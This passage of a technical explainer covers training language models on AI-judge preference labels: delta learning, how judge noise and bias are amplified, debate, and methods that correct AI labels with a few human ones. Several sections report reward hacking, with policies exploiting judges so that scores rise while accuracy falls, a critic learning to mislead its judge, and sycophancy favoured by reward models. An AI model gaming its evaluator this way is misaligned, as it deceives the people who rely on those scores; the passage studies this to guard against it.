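| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Size-labelled pairs only | 57.6 |
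| Size-labelled and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Switching the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 brought no gain when nearly all the responses were good. The developers suspect that the chosen and rejected responses had become too similar. But they changed the response models at the same time, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a better judge. The last row suggests that a judge contributes something that size labels lack.

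*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on size alone. Training a 1B OLMo 2 model on responses from many models, labelled by an AI judge, raised its average score by 4.80 points. When the responses instead came from one larger and one smaller model and were labelled by model size, the average score changed by −0.14 points across several such pairings.

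They trace the problem to style. If the larger model uses some feature in a share p_c of its responses and the smaller one in a share p_r, then a program that looks only at that feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

For example, if the larger model uses bold text in 80% of responses and the smaller one in 30%, bold text alone identifies the chosen response 75% of the time. The policy can reduce its loss by learning this cue instead of what makes a response good. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting separated chosen from rejected responses with a score of 0.83 for one pair of models and a perfect 1.00 for another.

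Using nine models to write the responses, still without a judge, increased the average gain for three of four students, including from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma 2 2B. The gains remained well below those from the judged dataset, perhaps because of the judge's labels or other differences between the datasets. Curci and colleagues don't explain why Geng and colleagues could match the results of a judged dataset using a single pair of models when training a 7B OLMo 2 model.

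### When the judge's strength matters

The quality difference in delta learning is between two responses, while the human–AI gap is between people's preference and the judge's on the same pair. A pair can have a large quality difference and almost no human–AI gap, as when one answer is so clearly useless that people and the judge both prefer the other.

A judge's biases also matter less when the two responses differ greatly in quality. Suppose the first response leads by 3 on people's Bradley–Terry scores, so 95% of people prefer it. Only the second response uses bold text, and the judge's bias toward bold text reduces the lead by 1. The judge still prefers the first response with a probability of 88%, which is 7 percentage points below the human figure. If the lead is only 0.5, 62% of people prefer the first response, but the same bias lowers the judge's probability to 38%, so the judge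 favours the second response and the human–AI gap grows to 24 points.

A weak judge, or a rule based on model size, can therefore be enough when one response is plainly better. When the responses are close, a judge needs to notice smaller differences and have weaker biases. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that even GPT-4 agreed with people much less often when two chatbots were about equally good. But none of these training experiments compared a weak and a strong judge on the same close pairs, so the effect of using a stronger judge on the final policy is still uncertain.

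The kind of quality the developer cares about also has to be easy to see. A fluent answer with a subtle error may be much worse than a plain correct one, but a judge that can't spot the error will choose the fluent one. Using a larger model as the judge helps little in deciding how cautious a response should be, because a more capable model's preferences aren't necessarily closer to what people want.

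A model can learn the wrong thing from correct labels if the better responses also consistently differ from the worse ones in another way, such as length. In about a fifth of the pairs labelled by model size in *Olmo 3*, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. A stronger judge wouldn't remove that pattern if the longer responses were in fact better. The developers instead dropped chat pairs in which the responses differed by more than 100 tokens, and accepted lower scores on some benchmarks in return for shorter answers.

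## What does the gap do to a model trained on AI labels?

Noise in the judge's labels weakens the preferences that a policy learns, and systematic bias adds preferences that people don't have. We can calculate both effects using the exact solution from the first section, in which the best policy is proportional to the reference model times exp(reward/β).

### Noise weakens a preference

Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response in a pair, but a software fault reverses a random 20% of the labels. The first response's share of the labels becomes

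0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

When a labeling fault lowers the share of labels favoring the first response from 80% to 68%, that response's lead over the second on the Bradley–Terry scale falls by nearly half, from log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, to log(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. The first response still ranks higher. Any preference will likewise weaken without reversing, as long as the fault reverses fewer than half of the labels.

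A smaller β can make up for the lost lead on one pair, but no single value works for every pair, because the same noise removes 40% of the lead when 55% of people prefer the first response and 59% when 95% do. Noise also makes each label less informative, so showing with the same confidence that a majority prefers the first response takes nearly four times as many labels when 68% of labels favor it as when 80% do.

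### Bias can grow much larger in the policy

Now suppose people don't care whether a response uses bold text, but the judge prefers the one that does 60% of the time when the two are otherwise equally good. The judge's preference adds log(0.60/0.40), or 0.405, to the score of every response with bold text:

r_AI = r_human + 0.405 · f

Here f is 1 if the response uses bold text and 0 if it doesn't. With this score, the odds of bold text under the exact solution are exp(0.405/β) times the odds under a policy trained on human labels.

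| β | Odds multiplied by | If 50% of responses would have had bold text | If 5% would have had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 75% |

With β = 0.1, a gap of 10 percentage points in preference probability becomes a gap of 48 points between the trained models.

Raising β reduces the effect of the bias, but it also limits the improvements that people want. At any β, bold text has the same effect on the policy as 0.405 points of human reward, so training favors a response with bold text and a plain one equally when 60% of people prefer the plain one.

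The judge's agreement rate may not reveal this bias. If two responses differ only in bold text, people choose between them at random, so any judge will match about half of their choices, even one that always picks the bold version.

The calculation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that the judge is biased about only one feature, which is unrelated to quality. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, so 98% is not a forecast. The calculation also covers only differences between the judge's preferences and people's. Lee and colleagues' RLAIF and RLHF policies wrote summaries of nearly equal length, as we would expect if people and the judge rewarded length about equally.

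Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a feature becomes more common in the general case, where responses that share the feature can have different scores. They studied human labels and the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the mathematics is the same for an AI judge. A feature becomes more common if exp(r/β) is higher on average among the reference model's responses with the feature than among those without it. (Their own β is the inverse of the one used here.)

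This condition amounts to comparing average scores when β is large, but a few responses with unusually high scores can decide the outcome when β is small. Suppose half of the reference model's responses have some feature, and those without it all score 0. Of those with it, 95% score −0.2 and 5% score 1, for an average of −0.14. With β = 1, the feature's share falls slightly, from 50% to 48%. With β = 0.1, it rises above 99%, and a developer who checked only average scores would wrongly expect it to fall.

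Shapira and colleagues tested the simpler prediction, about averages, with public reward models and factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models gave higher average scores to responses that agreed with the user than to responses that corrected the mistake. The researchers then drew several responses to each prompt from a language model and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. As the number of responses grew, agreement with the mistake became more common on the prompts where the reward models favored it and less common on the others. Best-of-N takes little compute and can show which behavior training would encourage, though it doesn't train the model itself.

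### How many labels can be wrong?

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the effect of noise by reversing random labels in the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF. Wu trained two reward models on the altered labels, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 other pairs whose labels were unchanged.

For the smaller model, the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were wrong. For the larger model, it halved at 33%. The calculation above gives a halving point of 25% for close pairs and less for one-sided ones. The larger model may have tolerated more wrong labels than this because a single pass through the data doesn't bring a reward model to its exact optimum. These percentages don't include the errors already in HH-RLHF's labels, so the total error rates were higher.

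A smaller score difference isn't a failure in itself, since the better response can still come out ahead. The changes in the reward model's verdicts are more informative. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy on the test pairs | Pairs on which the verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

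Accuracy here is the share of test pairs on which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people chose. With 10% of labels reversed, the higher-scoring response changed on one pair in nine, but most of these changes cancelled out and accuracy barely changed. A developer who knew the accuracy with clean labels would be able to see a fall of 4.5 points, but developers usually have only one set of labels, so they can't make that comparison.

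Wu also used the reward models for best-of-N selection, with up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The reward model trained on unaltered labels was the standard for judging the selected responses, so the test doesn't show what people would have preferred. By that standard, the model trained with half of the labels reversed did no better than picking a response at random. Yet its own scores rose steadily as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

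The effect of wrong labels depends on which pairs they fall on as well as how many there are. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while reversing them on the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. This is worrying for AI labels because AI judges disagree with people most often on close pairs. But the experiment reversed every label in the group, and an AI judge is unlikely to disagree with people on every close pair. If its choices on those pairs were near chance, the damage would be smaller.

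### Why the gap grows during training

Before training, developers usually measure an AI judge's agreement with people on responses from existing models. Training then makes the model produce more of whatever the judge scores highly, including responses the judge overrates. These may have been rare in the original sample, so the gap measured before training can be much smaller than the gap on the trained model's responses.

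This happens even if the judge's errors average zero at the start. Suppose each response's score is its quality plus a fixed error, and that quality and error are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of ten responses will score about 2.2 above average, but its quality will be only about 1.1 above average. For the best-scoring of a thousand, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Quality has improved, but the judge's overestimate has roughly doubled, from 1.1 to 2.3.

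Quality can also stop improving or fall if the judge's largest errors are much larger than the differences in quality between responses, or if those errors occur on worse responses. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as training that raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

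The first judge error that a policy exploits isn't necessarily the judge's worst, because a policy can't learn from responses it never produces. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplied how often the starting policy produced each error by how often the judge accepted it. The error with the highest product was the first to be exploited in all 12 main runs where a policy came to exploit its judge. The judge's error rate alone identified the first error exploited in only six of those runs.

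True quality is hard to observe, so the experiments on this growth use substitutes for people's judgments. Most use mathematics problems with known answers, and one important study uses a stronger AI.

### Training with reasoning and non-reasoning judges

For *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, researchers at Meta and Yale treated the open model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict its scores, from 0 to 9, on responses to a wide range of prompts. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b scored the trained policies' responses.

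Most policies trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually received the highest possible score from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a penalty for moving away from the reference model prevented it.

Policies trained with the best reasoning judges kept improving by both measures. The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of responses gave little warning of this difference. Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement measure in this table, works much like Cohen's kappa, with 1 for perfect agreement:

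| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | The policy's later scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria for each prompt | 0.90 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on final scores | 0.86 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising |

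The high scores were misleading. The researchers read about 100 responses from one high-scoring policy, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it consistently scored well without giving users what they had asked for. GPT-4.1 also overrated this small policy. On a creative writing benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each model with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy scored 90%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85%.

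A likely explanation is that the judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also acquired its weaknesses, so responses that misled them also misled it. The rising scores therefore show that a stronger AI is an unreliable substitute for people once a policy has trained against a similar judge, not that reasoning judges make better policies. The only human check in the main comparison was the researchers' own reading, which reversed the conclusion.

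### A judge's pass rate against correct answers

Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because the right answer is known. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Qwen3 4B wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted over ones it had rejected.

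After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the correct answers as the reward in an otherwise identical procedure, the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy didn't widen, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

The difference between the pass rate and accuracy is

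(1 − a) · w − a · m

where a is the policy's accuracy, w is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m is the share of right answers that it rejects. The difference can't exceed 1 − a, since a judge can only overrate answers that are wrong. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low in the main experiment by stopping the policy from reasoning before it answered. The other settings show how much this mattered:

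| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible difference | Difference after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| 8B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| 4B, harder version of GSM8K, with reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| 4B, factual questions | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

When a policy is usually right, the judge has few wrong answers to overrate, so the risk is greatest on tasks that the policy often fails. These are also the tasks where a developer most wants training to help. Even there, the effect doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, in three of five runs the judge's pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy, and in the other two the pass rate didn't rise.

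Judges from other companies gave limited protection. Google's Gemma 3 12B accepted 76% of the Qwen policy's wrong answers before training and 92% afterwards, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B accepted 48% before and 57% afterwards. When the training reward required three judges from different companies to agree, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge that had taken no part in training also accepted wrong answers more often.

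The judge, Qwen3 4B, made these mistakes even though it can solve 93% of the problems when allowed to reason. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be checked for an exact match. It has no obvious equivalent for questions of tone or caution, where the human–AI gap is a difference in preference and there is no correct answer to work out.

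### The judge's capability or its distance from the policy

How hard a judge is to exploit might depend only on its own ability, or on how far its ability exceeds the policy's. If the second account is right, a judge that works well today would become unsafe as policies improve. To compare the two accounts, Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K against eight judges, in 12 pairings.

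The table shows the results for the 0.5B policy after 150 training steps. Discrimination, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scored a random right answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Discrimination | Share of answers accepted | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
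| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Every judge accepted more answers by the end of training, but none made the policy more accurate, and the weaker judges made it much less accurate. The judges don't fully explain the lack of improvement, since training this small policy on the correct answers brought no clear gain either. For the 1.5B policy, training on the correct answers raised accuracy by about 5 points, while no judge produced a clear gain.

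Across the 12 pairings, judges with better discrimination ended up accepting fewer additional wrong answers, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the distance between judge and policy was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily be due to chance. A comparison Wang planned in advance also suggests that the judge's own ability matters more than this distance. The 3B Qwen judge was further ahead of the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B policy, yet the policy misled the 3B judge about three and a half times sooner.

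The evidence leans towards the judge's own ability but doesn't settle the question. With only 12 pairings, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well, so the experiment barely tests judges weaker than their policies, the case that most concerns people who worry about distance. Size is also a poor guide to ability, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters were misled to very different degrees.

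In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) weakened a judge while keeping the policy the same, and the policy exploited the judge faster. That result fits both accounts, because weakening the judge reduces both its ability and its lead over the policy. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to train increasingly strong policies against one judge, including policies much stronger than the judge.

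### Does debate help?

Debate is meant to make a weak judge more reliable by giving it a critic as capable as the model being trained. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model as both generator and critic. It wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, then argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

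Neither the judge nor the model in training saw the correct answers, which the researchers used to measure accuracy. They also trained a version directly on those answers as an upper benchmark:

| Reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers, although the gain was only two percentage points. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after the peak while the reward kept rising. This difference matters because a developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't tell when to stop training.

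Some of that stability may come from slower training, though this doesn't obviously explain the higher peak. To keep the two roles in balance, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the generator on only half of each batch, so it had less opportunity to exploit the judge in the same number of steps. Running the judge alone at the lower rate for longer would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic.

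Debate helped most when the judge was weak. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Adding a critic then made its verdicts more reliable, and letting the generator reply to the critic made them more reliable still. With the critic and the reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the stronger judge with only a critic.

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it soon won almost every debate, so the researchers had to restrict it to between 50 and 150 words. They expect debate training to fail this way by default unless something constrains the players. They also cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge. The two studies used different models and problems of different difficulty, so it isn't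 clear which result is more typical.

When Kenton and colleagues had the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy exploited the judge faster, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. Preference labels also come from comparing responses, which is the normal method for tasks without a right answer. Debate is untested on those tasks. A critic can point to a false step in a mathematical proof, but can only argue for a different preference about a response's tone, and the judge would still need to know which preference people share.

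## Can a small set of human labels correct a large set of AI labels?

The simplest way to combine human and AI labels is to use each for a different subject. Bai and colleagues used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. According to Lee and colleagues, the resulting policy did better than one trained only to imitate example answers.

Dividing the subjects between human and AI labels limits where the judge's biases can do harm, but it doesn't correct them. If the judge favours refusals more than people do, human labels for helpfulness won't measure that difference. To correct a judge, a developer needs to know how people would have answered the same question.

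### Why pooling keeps the bias

Another option is to train on both kinds of label together. Lee and colleagues tried this on summaries, training a new reward model on the existing human labels plus labels from PaLM 2 Large. Human raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone. After the correction for length, the figures were 61% and 67%. The uncorrected difference wasn't significant, and raters had no clear preference when they compared the two policies directly.

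This experiment provides little evidence about small sets of human labels, because the human set had about 92,000 pairs, enough that the AI labels could add little. Lee and colleagues suggest two other designs but didn't test them: collecting far more AI labels than human ones, and training a policy on AI labels first, then collecting human labels on its responses.

A more basic problem with pooling is that it averages the judge's bias with the human preference. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer response in 62% of them, while people would pick it in 50%. Adding 500 human labels lowers the longer response's share of the pool only to 61.4%. If the developer counts each human label 20 times, so that the two sets have equal weight, the share is still 56%. Collecting more AI labels then moves it back towards 62%.

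### Why correcting for noise doesn't remove bias

Several methods try to repair unreliable labels without any human ones. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same probability ε of being reversed, whatever the responses are like. They replace the DPO loss with

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) · loss(given label) − ε · loss(opposite label) ] / (1 − 2ε)

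Suppose ε, the share of labels that are reversed, is 20%, and the policy puts the better response ahead by 0.85 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The ordinary loss is 0.36 if the label is correct and 1.20 if it is reversed. The corrected losses are 0.07 and 1.49. Since 80% of labels are correct, the corrected loss averages 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 1.49, or 0.36, which equals the ordinary loss on a correct label.

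The correction removes the average effect of the noise, but noisy labels are still less informative. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the policy's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε). Because error also shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels to offset 20% noise and 25 times as many to offset 40%. The method also requires a value for ε, which the researchers choose by testing several.

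A directional bias breaks the assumption behind this method. In the length example, suppose the judge and people disagree on 20% of pairs, and the developer sets ε to 20%. Random reversals always pull a share towards 50%, so the method infers that the original share was further from 50% than the observed 62%:

(0.62 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.70

The policy would learn that people prefer the longer response 70% of the time, so the correction would increase the bias from 12 points to 20. Conservative DPO, an older method that treats each label as 80% certain, would give 57%. That is closer to the true 50% only because people in this example are indifferent to length. If they preferred the longer response 80% of the time, a method that pulls every share towards 50% would move away from the human preference.

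*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a loss that gives each pair its own probability that the label is reversed. When that probability is above 50%, training can push the policy towards the response labelled as worse. These probabilities could represent a judge's length bias, for example, if they were higher on pairs where the judge chose the longer response. But the judge's labels would look the same if people actually preferred longer responses, so the developer needs outside evidence of what people want.

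### Estimating the bias on doubly labelled pairs

Human labels can provide that evidence if they cover some pairs that the judge has also labelled. Suppose people and the judge both label another 500 pairs, drawn at random from the same source as the 10,000:

| | Person picks longer | Person picks shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks longer | 230 (46%) | 80 (16%) |
| Judge picks shorter | 20 (4%) | 170 (34%) |

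The judge picks the longer response in 62% of these pairs and people do so in 50%, so the estimated bias is 12 points. Subtracting it from the judge's 62% on the large set gives a corrected estimate of 50%. The bias is smaller than the 20% disagreement rate because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Only the judge picks the longer response in 16% of pairs and only people do so in 4%, a difference of 12 points.

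This method is called prediction-powered inference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write it as

estimate = judge's average on the N pairs + average of (human label − AI label) on the n pairs

The estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the AI judge is, as long as the pairs labelled by both humans and the judge are representative of the large set. A developer who chooses unrepresentative pairs has to weight them to compensate.

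The 500 human labels alone give an estimate of 50%, but the AI labels help to detect whether that sample is unrepresentative. If the judge had picked the longer response in 65% of the 500 pairs but only 62% of the 10,000, the small sample would probably contain too many pairs in which the longer response was better. The share of the 500 pairs in which humans preferred the longer response would then probably be too high as well, so the method would lower the estimate.

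The gain in precision comes from the estimate's variance:

variance = (variance of AI labels) / N + (variance of human label − AI label) / n

With the numbers above, the variance of the corrected estimate is 0.2356/10,000 + 0.1856/500, or about 0.00039. The variance from 500 human labels alone is 0.25/500, or 0.0005. The corrected estimate is therefore as precise as one from about 630 human labels.

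A better version applies only part of the correction when the AI labels are poor predictors of the human ones:

estimate = human average on the n pairs + λ · (judge's average on the N pairs − judge's average on the n pairs)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the first method. The best value here is about 0.61, which makes the estimate as precise as one from about 790 human labels. These are the 95% margins of error:

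| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI labels, uncorrected | 62% | ±1.0 points |
| 500 human labels alone | 50% | ±4.4 points |
| Full correction | 50% | ±3.9 points |
| Best weighting | 50% | ±3.5 points |

The uncorrected estimate has the smallest margin of error but is 12 points from the truth. More AI labels would barely improve the corrected estimates. Even with unlimited AI labels, the best weighting would be only as precise as an estimate from about 810 human labels, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small set of human labels.

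### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the DPO loss instead of a single percentage. Their method, debiased DPO, has three steps:

1. Calculate the average DPO loss on the large set, using the AI labels.
2. On each doubly labelled pair, calculate the loss with the AI label minus the loss with the human label, and take the weighted average of these residuals.
3. Subtract the second result from the first, and train the policy to minimise what remains.

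If the weights are right, the average residual is an unbiased estimate of how much the AI labels have distorted the loss. The corrected loss therefore equals, on average, the loss that human labels would have given. This is true for every policy, so the correction stays valid as training changes the policy's probabilities.

Suppose the policy gives the longer of two responses an implied lead of 0.85. The AI judge chose the longer response, but a person chose the shorter one. The loss is 0.36 with the AI label and 1.20 with the human label, so the residual, which is the first loss minus the second, is about −0.85. Subtracting the residual adds 0.85 to the loss, and the policy can lower this penalty by reducing the longer response's lead.

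In general, the penalty on such a pair equals the implied lead, m. When the disagreement goes the other way, the correction subtracts m. If the policy can learn only about length, disagreements of the first kind (16% of pairs) and the second (4%) together add (0.16 − 0.04) · m, or 0.12 · m, to the average loss. The policy then settles at m = 0, which matches people's indifference to length, rather than at m = log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, as it would without the correction.

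The correction on an individual pair has no lower limit, because m can keep falling. A policy large enough to memorise the doubly labelled pairs could reduce its loss by pushing m to extreme values on those where the human and AI labels differ, without learning anything general about length. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming bounded rewards and a policy of limited complexity. In practice, a developer would need to stop training early or check the policy on human labels kept out of training.

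### The weights

The weights matter when the doubly labelled responses come from a different model than the responses in the large set. For a pair of responses y₁ and y₂ to prompt x, the weight is

w = [ π_AI(y₁|x) / π_H(y₁|x) ] · [ π_AI(y₂|x) / π_H(y₂|x) ]

π_AI is the model that wrote the responses in the AI-labelled set, and π_H is the one that wrote those in the human-labelled set. A pair gets more weight if its responses are more typical of the AI-labelled set. This lets a developer reuse an existing human dataset, although the formula corrects only for differences in responses and not for differences in prompts.

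These weights can become extreme on long text. If π_AI gives each of 200 tokens a probability 1% higher than π_H does, the ratio is about 7 for one response, and the weight for a pair of such responses is about 54. A few pairs could then dominate the correction. In Xia and colleagues' main experiments, the doubly labelled pairs were a random sample of the large set, so the correct weight was always 1 and the results don't test this part of the method.

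### What the error bound says

Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained policy's average human reward can fall below that of the best policy. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

1/(β · c) × [ √(v/N) + √(v · ν/n) + √ν · (error in the weights) ]

- √(v/N) is the error from having a finite number N of AI-labelled pairs. v measures how complex the policies under consideration are.
- √(v · ν/n) is the error from having only n doubly labelled pairs. ν is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people, so a judge with four times the disagreement rate needs four times as many human labels to keep this term the same.
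- The last term comes from estimating the weights, and disappears if the developer knows them exactly.
- The factor 1/(β · c) multiplies everything, so errors in the labels cost more when β is small. c is a lower limit on the weights and on the reference model's probabilities.

The probability of any particular long response is tiny, so c is tiny and the bound is too large to predict a real policy's performance. The bound is more useful for showing what limits the method. Once N is large, more AI labels don't help. To improve the policy further, the developer needs more human labels, a judge that agrees with people more often, or better weights.

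### Debiasing without the Bradley–Terry model

Xia and colleagues' second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to the reference model's, without converting preferences into scores. During training, both models write responses to new prompts and the judge compares them. The method then estimates the judge's bias from pairs labelled by both people and the judge, weighted by how likely the two models are to write those responses, and subtracts it.

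The main advantage of DIPO is that errors in the judge and errors in the weights are largely multiplied together, so if each is 10%, their combined effect is on the order of 1%. The disadvantage is that the weights depend on the current policy. As the policy moves away from the models that wrote the doubly labelled responses, fewer of those pairs resemble what it now writes. The algorithm limits extreme weights to keep training stable, but this can bring back some of the bias.

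On film reviews, DIPO won 87.4% of comparisons with the reference model, while the corresponding method without debiasing won 79.9%. With all the true labels, the win rate was 96.4%. On summaries, an offline method without debiasing did slightly better than DIPO, and giving the human labels extra weight helped more than debiasing alone.

### The results mostly test noise

The published results for debiased DPO look strong. In each experiment, a fifth of the pairs had a true label as well as an AI one. The pooled policy used all the available labels without a correction, and the last column shows a policy trained on true labels for every pair. These are win rates, with the policies for summaries and dialogue set to give nearly deterministic responses:

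| Task | Source of AI labels | Pooled | Debiased | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 40% of true labels reversed | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 40% of true labels reversed | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 40% of true labels reversed | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue | Qwen3 1.7B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

Xia and colleagues made the "AI" labels in the first three rows by reversing 40% of the true labels at random, rather than by using an AI judge. These errors are noise, not systematic bias, so Chowdhury and colleagues' method could also correct them if it had the right reversal rate.

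Some of the "human" labels weren't human either. GPT-4o mini supplied the true labels for the film reviews. In the last row, the larger Qwen3 30B supplied the "human" labels and also judged the final policies, while Qwen3 1.7B supplied the AI labels. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs, and their disagreements may well have followed features of the responses, so this is the most realistic of the four tests. Debiasing closed about 60% of the distance between the pooled policy and the policy trained on all the true labels, compared with 77% to 92% when the errors were random.

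None of the result tables includes a policy trained only on the fifth of pairs with true labels. This is a serious omission, because randomly reversing 40% of the AI labels leaves almost no information in them. In the length example, with an AI judge that has this error rate, 500 doubly labelled pairs would be only as useful as about 300 human labels under the full correction, which Debiased DPO uses, and 520 under the best weighting. Debiased DPO's gains over pooling may therefore come mostly from reducing the influence of bad labels, and discarding all the AI labels might have worked equally well.

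### Tests with a real AI judge

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a nearly identical method on models that generate images from text, using real AI labels. The training data had human labels for 1,250 pairs of images and AI labels for another 3,750. The AI labels came from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can interpret images, and agreed with people's labels about 80% of the time.

They trained two image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, on pairs from two datasets. The scores below come from PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer:

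| Training labels | SD 1.5, FiFA | SDXL, FiFA | SD 1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, pooled | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, debiased | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

Pooling did worse than using the human labels alone in the first column. Debiasing beat the human labels alone in every column and beat pooling in three of the four. The gains were small on HPDv2, where quadrupling the number of human labels also helped little or not at all.

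Pham and colleagues show that their method amounts to changing the training targets. Normally the target is 1 if the first image is better and 0 if the second is. Pairs without a human label keep the judge's label. For those with one, the target becomes

AI label + (total pairs / human-labelled pairs) × (human label − AI label)

If people label a quarter of the pairs, the ratio is 4. When the judge chose the second image and a person chose the first, the target is 4 instead of 1. In the opposite case, it is −3. The targets are this large because each disagreement also represents similar mistakes among the three quarters of pairs that people didn't label.

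The best evidence that this corrects bias comes from a comparison with random errors. Since Qwen2.5-VL was wrong about 20% of the time, Pham and colleagues also made a set of labels by reversing 20% of the human ones at random. They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods designed for unreliable labels:

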